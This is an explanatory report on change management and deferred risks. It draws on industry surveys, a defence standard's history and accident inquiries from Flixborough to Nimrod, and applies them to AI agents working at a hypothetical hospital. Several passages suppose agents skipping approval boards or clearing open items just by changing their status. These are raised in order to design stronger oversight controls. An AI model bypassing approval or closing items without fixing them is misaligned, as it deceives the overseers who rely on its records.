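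Old technology could have a similar influence. According to Simmons & Simmons, the FCA linked heavy reliance on it to more failed and emergency changes, and only 8 per cent of respondents didn't rely on it at all. A bank with a fragile 30-year-old system has good reason to keep a cautious change board, and it will also have more failures than a bank with newer systems.

The FCA's sample covered many changes but only roughly 24 firms, a number implied by Out-Law's figure of about 80 customer-facing incidents per firm. With 24 firms, a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant. The regulator also reported links with several other practices.

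DORA's results depend more on opinion than the FCA's do. The same person described both the approval process and the team's performance, so someone frustrated with the paperwork may have described both too negatively. The FCA used firms' own records of changes and incidents, but relied on questionnaires for much of what it knew about governance. Most of the firms that answered were confident in their ability to assess risks, but the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the regulator's other findings did not support that confidence. The *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey by Puppet and CircleCI, which both sell automation tools, also found change management most effective where approval was less rigid and testing more automated.

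An organisation could get a better answer by randomly assigning medium-risk changes to review by a board or by a colleague. It could tell engineers which review applies before they write the request, so that the results would include any deterrent effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the incident rate from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent, it would need about 2,900 changes in each group. A human team might need years to make those 5,800 changes, but agents making 400 a day would need about two weeks.

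### The cancelled defence standard and its return

In the 1990s the US Department of Defense set out to make buying weapons cheaper, and a 1996 law directed federal agencies to use standards written by outside bodies. One of these, EIA-649, replaced the department's own configuration management standard, MIL-STD-973, in September 2000. A year later, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Cancellation of MIL-STD-973* (2001) removed the old standard from the department's procurement regulations.

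The new standard described principles. Its later foreword said it was "not written as a requirements document, per se", and defence contracts applied it inconsistently, according to *EIA-649-1 Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (Gurule and Christensen, 2015). As late as October 2009, an official notice reproduced by EverySpec described the new standard as almost a complete duplicate of the old one. In 2010 the Air Force told the department's standards council that it needed the old standard back. In 2011 a working group concluded that no suitable standard existed.

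The Army issued an interim standard in March 2013, and the permanent replacement, EIA-649-1, followed in November 2014 after its drafters dealt with more than 3,750 comments. EIA-649-1 states what a contractor "shall" do, but each programme must choose the requirements that suit it, using a worksheet that lists them all. SAE, the engineering society that publishes the standard, now advises against putting all of it into a contract. The department thus restored specific obligations without returning to one fixed procedure for everyone.

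Specialists evidently found principles alone too vague to enforce, but Gurule and Christensen give no figures for failures or costs under either system. Christensen also chaired the group that wrote the new standard. In 1993, a year after publishing the old standard, the department had to respond to complaints about its forms and about who was supposed to do what. Vague wording could cause the same problem in a policy for agents. If the policy calls for "appropriate approval of significant changes", every team will probably adopt a different practice, whereas a list of requirements lets a team drop some of them openly and give a reason.

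### Faster delivery with AI

In 2025, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people about how AI affects software teams, and 90 per cent of them used AI at work, according to *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025). Greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery, unlike the year before, but still with less stable delivery. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvement was not huge.

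Harvey and DeBellis think AI increases the number of changes and so exposes weaknesses in how teams check them. They recommend strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback, and do not suggest bringing back approval boards. Like the earlier surveys, theirs shows only correlations.

Data that software tools record automatically do not rely on self-report, but the companies that publish them usually sell such tools. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the newsletter of one such company, CircleCI, covers more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. It reports that the success rate for runs on the main version of teams' software had recovered from a five-year low. Most teams were still not delivering faster, because they were starting work more quickly than they could review and merge it. On a typical day, 40 per cent more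 runs were active on unmerged work than at the start of the year.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* found that as organisations used more AI, the volume of work rose and its quality fell at every later stage, including in live systems. Faros presents this as a challenge to DORA's view that good engineering practices protect a team. Both could be right, because a change can pass its tests and still fail once people use it.

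*AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) also treats code review as a bottleneck, which suggests that review by colleagues can cause the same delays as review by a board. The average wait in days is the number of changes in the queue divided by the number that reviewers finish each day. If they finish 20 a day, the wait is five days when 100 changes are queued and seven when 140 are, and the longer wait gives developers more reason to bundle changes together. An organisation that uses agents could limit how many requests each agent may have open at once, and require every request to be small enough to undo on its own.

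## Accident inquiries into changes made outside the procedure

An approval rate covers only changes submitted for approval. The best evidence on changes that bypassed the procedure comes from official inquiries and companies' own reports after serious failures. Five such failures between 1974 and 2024 show four ways this happened: nobody submitted a request, the organisation misclassified the change, somebody applied it to only part of the system, or nobody recorded it.

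### No request: the Flixborough bypass

The Flixborough works, near Scunthorpe in England, made a raw material for nylon. Hot cyclohexane, a liquid comparable to petrol, flowed through a chain of six pressurised reactors. On 27 March 1974 staff found the fifth reactor leaking from a crack about six feet long. The next morning managers decided to remove the reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe.

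The post of works engineer was vacant, and nobody on site had the training and authority to deal with an unusual mechanical engineering problem. According to the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the court of inquiry, nobody at the meeting saw the bypass as more than "a routine plumbing job". The openings it had to connect were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so fitters welded three lengths of pipe into a bent pipe and connected each end to bellows, flexible sections that let the pipework expand.

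Engineers checked that a straight pipe of that size could carry the flow and withstand the pressure. Nobody calculated the forces on a bent pipe between two bellows, which included a thrust of about 38 tonnes. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. In its guide, the bellows manufacturer warned against using this arrangement without proper support, but nobody consulted the guide. One engineer sketched a support, but nobody built it.

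Staff tested the bypass for leaks at 9 kilograms per square centimetre, just above the working pressure of 8.8 but below the 11 at which the safety valves opened. The plant was running again by 1 April, and the bypass gave no trouble for two months. On 1 June it ruptured and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaging almost 2,000 houses, shops and factories. Forty years later, Turney, in *Flixborough*, still ranked it as the worst disaster at a process plant on the UK mainland, a category that excludes the offshore platform Piper Alpha.

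The court recommended that engineers design, build, test and maintain every modification to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that a competent person inspect and test hazardous pressure systems after any significant modification, before they went back into use. Mundy (2024) points out in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* that few people in 1974 appreciated the need for what engineers now call management of change.

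In 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a standard for highly hazardous chemicals that requires a written procedure for changes to a plant. A "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the existing design specification, is exempt. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effects on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Guidance attached to the standard advises employers to set time limits on temporary changes and monitor them, because these changes otherwise tend to become permanent.

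A time limit on the Flixborough bypass would have helped only if it had been shorter than two months, and the bypass could have failed on its first day. Temporary changes, including agents' workarounds, therefore need a proper design review as well as a time limit. If an agent wrote a script to restart the hospital's faulty billing program every night, somebody should test the script before its first use and set a date for its removal.

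### No request despite a procedure: Swedbank

Swedbank, Sweden's largest banking group by number of customers, had a change control procedure, which Flixborough seems to have lacked. In April 2022 its staff changed a system that supported 49 important services, including mobile and online banking. They were preparing to report information that new EU sanctions required by 27 May.

The bank's rules required the change to have a formal request, an assessment of risks and impact, a recovery plan and the approval of the change advisory board. It had none of these, according to *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), the decision by the Swedish financial regulator, Finansinspektionen. The bank also failed to tell the supplier that had developed the system, although the supplier had earlier expressed uncertainty about the intended change.

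Somebody then set the system's parameters incorrectly. On the evening of 28 April the system stopped about 1.7 million deposits, and almost 960,000 customers saw the wrong balance in their accounts. About 160,000 could not make payments. While correcting the fault, the bank delayed another 2.1 million payments and credited some cash deposits twice, so some customers spent money they did not have. The technical errors lasted until 4 May.

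A change board might not have noticed the wrong parameter. But one of its duties was to check whether changes coincided with salary payments, and staff made this change when most people in Sweden were being paid and settling their bills. Swedbank thought that skipping the procedure had probably slowed its analysis of the fault and made the effects worse.

The bank argued that its internal control was adequate because managers, separate control functions and external auditors monitored compliance with the procedure. Finansinspektionen replied that none of them had caught the deviation, and fined the bank 850 million kronor (roughly $80 million). Checking a list of change requests could not have revealed a change that had no request. Finding it would have taken a configuration audit, as at the Millstone nuclear plant.

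After the incident, Swedbank introduced more extensive annual training and began building a function into the system to ensure that changes followed the procedure. For agents, the built-in function is the more useful remedy, because an agent acting with an operator's permissions could skip the board as easily as the staff did.

### Wrong class: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows and loads early when a computer starts. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. One kind, new versions of the program, went through extensive automated and manual testing. CrowdStrike then released these versions in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

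Updates to the rules for detecting attacks had to go out faster. CrowdStrike treated them as configuration data, not code, and checked them with a program called the Content Validator. The company did not release them in stages, and customers could not delay them.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, a symbol that accepts anything, because the program then never tried to read the missing value. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in that field, and so did the four rules released in March and April.

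At 04:09 UTC on 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that did require a particular value there. The validator passed it because it, too, was designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. When the program tried to read a value that did not exist, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but it had already disabled millions of Windows devices, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. It took ten days for about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon to come back online.

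CrowdStrike says it released the rule partly because four earlier ones had worked. None of those had used the 21st field, so they did not test it. Even if they had, four successes would rule out only a failure rate above about 53 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). An agent's record of harmless changes is similarly poor evidence that its first change of a new kind will be harmless.

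CrowdStrike's mistake had the same effect as putting a dangerous type of change in the standard class, though the company does not call it a misclassification. The rules were data, as CrowdStrike said, but faulty data could stop a computer as completely as faulty code. The class of a change should therefore depend on the worst damage a faulty version could do and how quickly somebody could repair it, even when software assigns the class. If the software's list puts "settings" in the low-risk class, an agent can change the hospital's connection limit without review, so somebody needs to examine the list as carefully as any individual change.

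CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages too, pausing after each stage to look for problems, and lets customers control when they receive them. Computers crashed soon after loading the faulty rule, so releasing it to a small group first would probably have exposed the fault that every test had missed.

### Incomplete application: Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. In July 2012 it prepared its order router, a program that sends customers' orders to the markets, for a trading scheme due to open on the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August.

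The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and counted the shares bought or sold so it could stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete, and did not retest it. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order.

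Knight's technicians installed the code on a few servers at a time, beginning on 27 July, but one technician missed the last of the eight servers. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, nobody checked the installation and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag on incoming orders started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

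The eighth server sent out millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost more than $460 million on the unwanted positions. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

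While trying to stop the losses, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse, because orders still arriving with the flag set now started Power Peg on those servers too. A rollback plan therefore has to cover everything that changed together, including data already on its way to the servers. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but the staff had no procedure for deciding when to do it.

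Knight's gradual installation gave little protection because no orders for the new scheme arrived until the day it opened. A staged release can expose a fault only if people use the changed part during the early stages.

The SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the losses. Software could do this check better than a second technician, by comparing a fingerprint of the code on each of the eight servers with the approved version. The list of servers has to come from somewhere other than the agent or technician who did the work. Removing unused code would also help, because a later change can restart it by accident.

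Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The case was the first in which the SEC enforced its rule on brokers' access to the markets.

### No record: Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at nearly 15,000 feet, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills the opening for an emergency exit that an airline does not need. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards and coming free, but all four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Investigators said that even one of them could have prevented the accident (Michigan Public, 2025).

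Boeing's factory workers had opened the door plug so that a supplier could replace damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. Such a record cancelled the earlier acceptance, listed the steps for reinstalling the part and called for a new inspection. The table follows the aircraft and its paperwork through the factory, as described in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

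| Date in 2023 | What happened to the aircraft | What the records contained |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | The fuselage arrived with the plug bolted shut | The supplier's entry for fitting all four bolts |
| 1 September | Workers found five damaged rivets | A report of the defect and an order to repair it |
| 18 September | Somebody opened the plug | Messages about access to the rivets, but no removal record |
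| 19 September | Somebody closed the plug without the bolts | No entry for the closure |
| 20 September | Wall panels already covered the plug | An inspector's final signature for the job that included the rivets |
| 31 October | Boeing delivered the aircraft | Still no removal record |

The inspector who signed on 20 September checked only that the steps in the paperwork had signatures, without looking at the aircraft. Nobody had made a removal record, so the paperwork contained no step for the bolts. Two weeks earlier, a mechanic had wrongly recorded the rivets as replaced when somebody had only painted over them. Boeing's inspectors caught that error because they had an entry to compare with the aircraft, but without a removal record they had no reason to check the bolts.

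Staff discussed access to the rivets in a message system that Boeing used to resolve production problems, and one person wrote there that any removal needed a record first. A photograph in a text message showed the closed plug with three bolts missing and the fourth position out of view. But these messages were not production records, so they did not trigger an inspection. None of the workers who gave evidence said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

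The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and gave more space to exceptions than to cases that required a record. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years without solving the problem. Workers also had little practice with door plugs. The factory built about 30 aircraft a month, but from 2022 until September 2023 it had records of plug removals on only six aircraft. The only member of the door team with real experience of opening the plugs was on leave on 18 and 19 September.

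Boeing proposed physical safeguards that do not rely on anyone remembering the paperwork. Extra fittings would hold the plug in place without the bolts, and workers could not install the wall panel until the fittings were engaged. Cords would also keep removed bolts hanging beside their holes, where people could see them.

A complete log of an agent's commands can have the same weakness as Boeing's messages. Suppose an agent suspends the hospital's nightly backups to free disk space while it restarts the database, and then forgets to resume them. The log would contain the command, but nobody would have to act on it. The control software should open a task when the agent suspends the backups and close it only after a new backup succeeds.

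### Limits of accident inquiries

Inquiries begin with a failure and work backwards, so they cannot establish how much a missed step raises the risk. If a fifth of an organisation's changes skipped the procedure and this had no effect on safety, a fifth of its accidents would still follow those changes, and an inquiry into any one of them would find a missing request or signature. The five cases here also exclude accidents that followed fully approved changes, although the financial firms studied by the UK's regulator had many incidents from major changes that their boards had approved.

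Boeing's history suggests that most missed steps do no visible harm. Between 2018 and 2023, 16 compliance problems involved the removal instruction, including some with missing records, and no comparable accident followed until 2024. Finansinspektionen had investigated only one incident at Swedbank, so it did not conclude that the bank regularly lost control of its changes.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the US accident board, said the deficiencies behind the door plug accident "should have been evident" to Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to CBS News. Ten years of trouble with the removal instruction support her view. But in the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations during audits at the factory, and none referred to that instruction. Someone with only the audit findings would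 have put other problems first. Knight's 97 e-mails look like an obvious warning now, but staff at the time had no reason to treat such messages as urgent.

Some claims about what would have prevented an accident are better supported than others. The Flixborough court concluded that a pressure test to the British Standard would almost certainly have broken the bypass before it could do harm, and investigators could support this by testing pipes and bellows. The court also thought that a qualified works engineer would have kept the plant shut, and that the delay would have given people time to notice the problems with the bypass. This second claim depends on guesses about how several people would have behaved, and the court admitted that it could not be certain.

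The physical cause of the Flixborough explosion is still disputed. The court firmly rejected a theory that a nearby 8-inch pipe failed first, but HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a page from the UK safety regulator, still says that a fire on that pipe may have caused the rupture. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, describes a later theory that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane, turned to steam and caused a sudden rise in pressure. If so, a better bypass might also have failed. Whichever theory is right, there is evidence that nobody designed or tested the bypass properly.

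Inquiries can also lead to remedies that are too narrow. The Flixborough court blamed a coincidence of unlikely errors that was "very unlikely ever to be repeated". That may be true of the exact combination, but people still modify equipment without a proper review. Less than a year before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after the market had opened. Knight corrected that fault, but the SEC criticised it for not asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

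An organisation would have to count the missed steps that caused no trouble to find out how much a missed step matters. Boeing could not easily do this, because an unrecorded removal leaves little to count. It should be more practical with agents, because regular automated configuration audits would find many unapproved changes whether or not they had done any damage. The organisation could then compare the incident rate of those changes with that of approved changes of the same kind.

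## How open items were lost: evidence from inquiries and audits

Writing a problem down does not guarantee that anyone will deal with it. The losses of two Space Shuttles, the oil platform Piper Alpha and a British military aircraft between 1986 and 2006 killed 195 people. Before each disaster, people had recorded unfinished work or unresolved dangers, but others carried on because they did not know about them or had decided that the risk was acceptable.

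### What a deferral needs

In the hospital's entry for its faulty billing program, five elements each guard against a different way of losing the item.

| Element | Entry for the billing program | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of the billing team, by name | Everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with the fault |
| Reason | The team has no time before spring, and 300 connections should last until then | Nobody notices when the reason stops being true |
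| Expiry date or trigger | 1 April, or 250 connections in use, whichever comes first | The postponement becomes permanent |
| Link to the items affected | The entry appears whenever anyone proposes a change to the database or the billing program | People working on the database never see it |
| Rule for closing | The number of connections stays level for two weeks after the repair | Somebody closes the entry because it is old |

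The trigger matters because new evidence can arrive before the review date. If the program uses up connections faster than expected, the hospital should reconsider in January rather than wait for the April review.

### Piper Alpha and the missing valve

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had two pumps for condensate, a liquid of light hydrocarbons such as propane. It normally ran one and kept the other on standby. On 6 July 1988 the standby, pump A, was out of service for maintenance. Workers had also removed its relief valve, which protected it from excess pressure, and covered the open pipework with metal plates. The pump maintenance and the valve work had separate permits to work, forms that authorise a job and should warn others about it.

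The day shift ended at six o'clock with the valve still off, according to JPT's *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster*. At the handover, people discussed the pump but not the valve. CCPS's *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013) recounts that no one had noted the valve in the control room or maintenance log, and that some workers already knew handovers and logs were often inadequate.

At about 9.45 p.m. the working pump stopped and would not restart. With neither pump running, Piper Alpha and two other platforms would have had to shut down. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* explains why pump A looked like a reasonable choice. The operators would have known that it was awaiting maintenance, but the work had not begun and the fault was not especially serious. The way the platform organised its permits would have kept them from knowing that a valve was missing. Human Factors 101's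 *Piper Alpha* points out that nobody at the pump could have seen the gap, since the valve belonged in the module above.

Restarting pump A most likely released the condensate that caused the first explosion. According to AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history*, 165 of the 226 people aboard died, along with two rescuers. The fire left little physical evidence, so the account of the restart relies heavily on witnesses.

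The permit for the valve existed, but nothing linked it to pump A. If the platform had filed every permit under the equipment that the job made unsafe, anyone who looked up pump A would have found both permits. A lock on the pump's controls that opened only after the last permit closed would have been safer still, because it would have worked even if nobody checked the permits.

A better handover would also have helped, but repeated handovers are a poor way to preserve information. If each handover passes on 95 per cent of open items and there are two handovers a day, an item that stays open for a week has a 49 per cent chance (0.95¹⁴) of being passed on at all 14. An agent that keeps nothing between tasks needs a handover at the start of every task. The hospital's control software should therefore look up the open items on everything a change might affect and block the change if one of them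 makes it unsafe.

The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* reports that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed both the handover and the way people used the permit system, and made 106 recommendations. The evidence for what the operators did not know is fairly strong. It is harder to say how many accidents a lock or a better filing system prevents, because no one records the restarts that never happen.

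### Challenger's waivers

The Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of sections joined end to end. At each joint, two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986 a joint on Challenger leaked, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Engineers had doubted for years that the second O-ring in the booster joint would work as a backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted in December 1982 that it might not. The Shuttle's rules required the joint to survive a single failure, so it needed a waiver. NASA granted one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

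Several managers believed the second ring would still work unless the sizes of the parts combined in the worst possible way. The waiver did not mention this assumption, so nobody had a written reason to reopen the waiver when new evidence arrived. A 1985 test measured whether a ring stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart the way the joint did. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The joint was at 31°F when Challenger launched.

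NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the Shuttle's booster joints in April 1984, after hot gas damaged rings on both boosters during a flight. The review was due on 30 May. By then Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had sent only a plan, and the company did not give its full answer until August 1985. The missed deadline did not stop any launches, and the Shuttle flew eight times in between.

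In June 1985 engineers took apart a joint at the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches to erosion. They had calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, assuming the ring would seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, such a constraint applied until engineers resolved the problem or had good grounds to conclude that it would not occur on a given flight.

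Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight. He had waived it six times by Challenger's last launch, and on five of those six flights hot gas had again reached at least one seal. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

According to Mulloy, a waiver required engineers to check before each flight whether the latest damage fell within past experience and whether earlier tests still justified flying. But each damaged joint that came back safely became part of that experience, which made similar damage easier to accept next time.

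One of the remedies also made damage more common. NASA had raised the air pressure in a prelaunch leak test to make sure that the first ring could seal. The air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, letting hot gas through. Nozzle joints had problems on 12 per cent of flights at the lowest test pressure and 88 per cent at the highest. Counting the damage after each attempted fix should have been enough to reopen the item.

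### Two reports for one problem

Challenger's leak was in a field joint, which workers assembled at the launch site, rather than in a nozzle joint. Marshall tracked field joints in a separate problem report with no launch constraint. According to a March 1984 entry, more erosion was possible but was no reason to stop flying, because the calculated maximum erosion was 0.090 inches and an O-ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing.

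By June 1985, the nozzle joint had shown that this kind of calculation could be badly wrong. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joint at the same time. He replied that damage to a second ring was new and more serious than earlier damage. A link between the two reports might have prompted somebody to ask Ride's question six months before the accident. At the hospital, two agents might log slow appointments and failed billing runs as unrelated faults, even though the same database causes both. The software should therefore group open items that share a dependency.

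### Closing a problem without fixing it

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a letter with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, including plans for future tests. Thiokol's request to NASA acknowledged that a full solution would take some time. When the Commission asked Russell why he wanted to close a problem he was still trying to fix, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

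On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, somebody marked the reports as closed. Mulloy told the Commission that the staff who ran the tracking system had done this by mistake, and that this was why the constraint did not come up as an open item in Challenger's readiness review. The mistake can only partly explain the omission, because the top-level review took place on 15 January, before the closure. A December entry recording that Thiokol had requested closure may already have kept the constraint from coming up as an open item.

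An agent told to clear old items from the hospital's register could do so in seconds by changing their status. The control software should therefore run the test named in the entry and close the item only if the test passes. It should send any item that has been open for six months to somebody more senior.

### Columbia and the foam

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and damaged the Shuttle's wing. Hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth, and the seven people aboard died. The Shuttle's specification prohibited debris from the critical part of the tank. But over 22 years NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

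The foam that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam, shaped by hand, at the point where the external tank was attached to the Shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found six earlier flights that had lost foam from the same place.

| Date of flight | Foam lost from or around the ramp | What NASA did with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Logged an anomaly and closed it after repairing the Shuttle's tiles |
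| January 1990 | Damage up to 28 inches across, extending into the ramp | Logged an anomaly and made small holes to let trapped gas escape |
| June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| October 1992 | A corner 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until after the Columbia accident |
| March 1994 | A piece 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice until after the Columbia accident |
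| October 2002 | A piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which damaged a booster | Assigned an "action" to find the cause |

An anomaly was the stricter category, because NASA had to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. In October 2002 the team that analysed launch photographs recommended logging an anomaly. The programme's control board instead assigned an action, asking the managers of the fuel tank to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. The deadline for the action then slipped until after Columbia's flight. Because the item was only an action, NASA's rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's readiness review, and it does not appear in the review documents.

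At the review for the flight before Columbia's, NASA's safety office put the chance that no foam would come off the same area at 99 per cent. The Board later calculated that the left ramp lost foam on about 10 per cent of flights. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss during the two flights that NASA scheduled before the answer was due was

1 − 0.9² = 0.19,

or 19 per cent, compared with 2 per cent on NASA's figure.

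The labels did not fit the problem either. NASA defined an accepted risk as one that people understood, could not completely eliminate and considered unlikely to recur, but foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. NASA's main problem database recorded only the foam strikes that somebody had declared anomalies, so anyone looking for a trend there would also have missed the October strike, which had been given the weaker label.

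A stricter label would have brought the foam problem to managers before Columbia flew, and the Board thought that they might then have taken the strike on Columbia more seriously. It would not have guaranteed a solution. NASA had logged earlier foam losses as anomalies and tried several remedies without stopping them, and in 1992 it began launching with some such anomalies still open. The lesson for a register of open items is that lowering a rating should require its own approval, as should moving a deadline past the next event that the problem could affect.

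Some warnings had no clear owner. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off the Shuttle Atlantis, which may have escaped worse damage only because there was a thick aluminium plate underneath. Investigators recommended that "the program" look for ways to eliminate debris or reduce the damage it could do. Fourteen years later NASA had not solved the problem of foam debris or made the Shuttle much better at withstanding impacts. NASA had a hazard report on debris, but its procedures provided for updating such reports only when engineers changed a design or replaced a component, not when something went wrong in flight.

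### Thousands of waivers

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA listed 5,396 Shuttle hazards. NASA placed 4,222 of them in its most serious categories, for failures that could destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of those had waivers. More than 36 per cent of these waivers (at least 1,164) had not been reviewed in ten years.

Reviewing every waiver once in two years would have required reviewing six or seven each working day. The database made this harder, because only the most expert users could search its waiver section effectively. With so many waivers, a manager could hardly tell which had become more dangerous since approval. The programme could have given each waiver an expiry date and granted no more than its engineers had time to review. It would then have had to fix some of the problems or openly choose which ones to accept.

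A high number of waivers could be justified, because the Shuttle could not have had a backup for everything. A wing or a fuel tank, for example, may have no practical substitute. But a committee that examined the system in 1988, after the Challenger accident, found that NASA had few consistent criteria for granting waivers. The written justifications seemed biased towards proving the design safe, and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it.

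### Who should grant a waiver

Mulloy could impose a launch constraint and waive it, and was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. The Columbia board wanted NASA to take the power to waive technical requirements from managers who had to meet budgets and schedules, and give it to an independent technical authority. It pointed to SUBSAFE, which grants few waivers and does not let programme managers adjust requirements on their own.

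The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets had a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones, though the two groups may have differed in age and design. Because the Corporation checks far more than waivers, the comparison is better evidence for independent checking in general than for any particular rule about exceptions.

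NASA's experience after 2003 is inconclusive. In a status report published by SpaceRef, reviewers of its return to flight credited the workforce with progress on the board's individual recommendations but thought that leadership failures had made the effort slower and more expensive. The Shuttle then flew 22 more times without losing a crew. If the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights had continued, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 67 per cent.

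For agents, independence is easier to arrange. The agent that wants an exception should have no permission to grant or renew it, and neither should the person who set its deadline. After two renewals, say, the request could go to somebody more senior, along with a list of everything that has gone wrong since the first. Under that rule, Mulloy's superiors would have learned of the O-ring constraint within a few flights.

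### Nimrod's unfinished safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, without any enemy involvement, and all 14 people aboard died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explained that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) is the report of the official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. A large part of it concerns the aircraft's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report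 Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. (The two groups may overlap, so the percentages can't safely be added.) The ministry accepted the safety case anyway.

An unclassified hazard is a particular problem because nobody has decided how serious it is, so it can't be prioritized. Haddon-Cave attributed the poor work to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed people, according to his speech in Judiciary UK's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*.

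Finishing the open entries might not have saved XV230. Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case was full of errors and "missed the key dangers" (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*). In his review, he still considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident. If the ministry had refused to accept unfinished work, it would at least have had a reason to re-examine it.

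The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires the log to contain, for each evaluated hazard, either a recommendation for further action or a formal explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable. The log must also show who decided what, or at least what was decided, when and why. Under this guidance, "open" could describe work in progress but not the outcome of a finished assessment.

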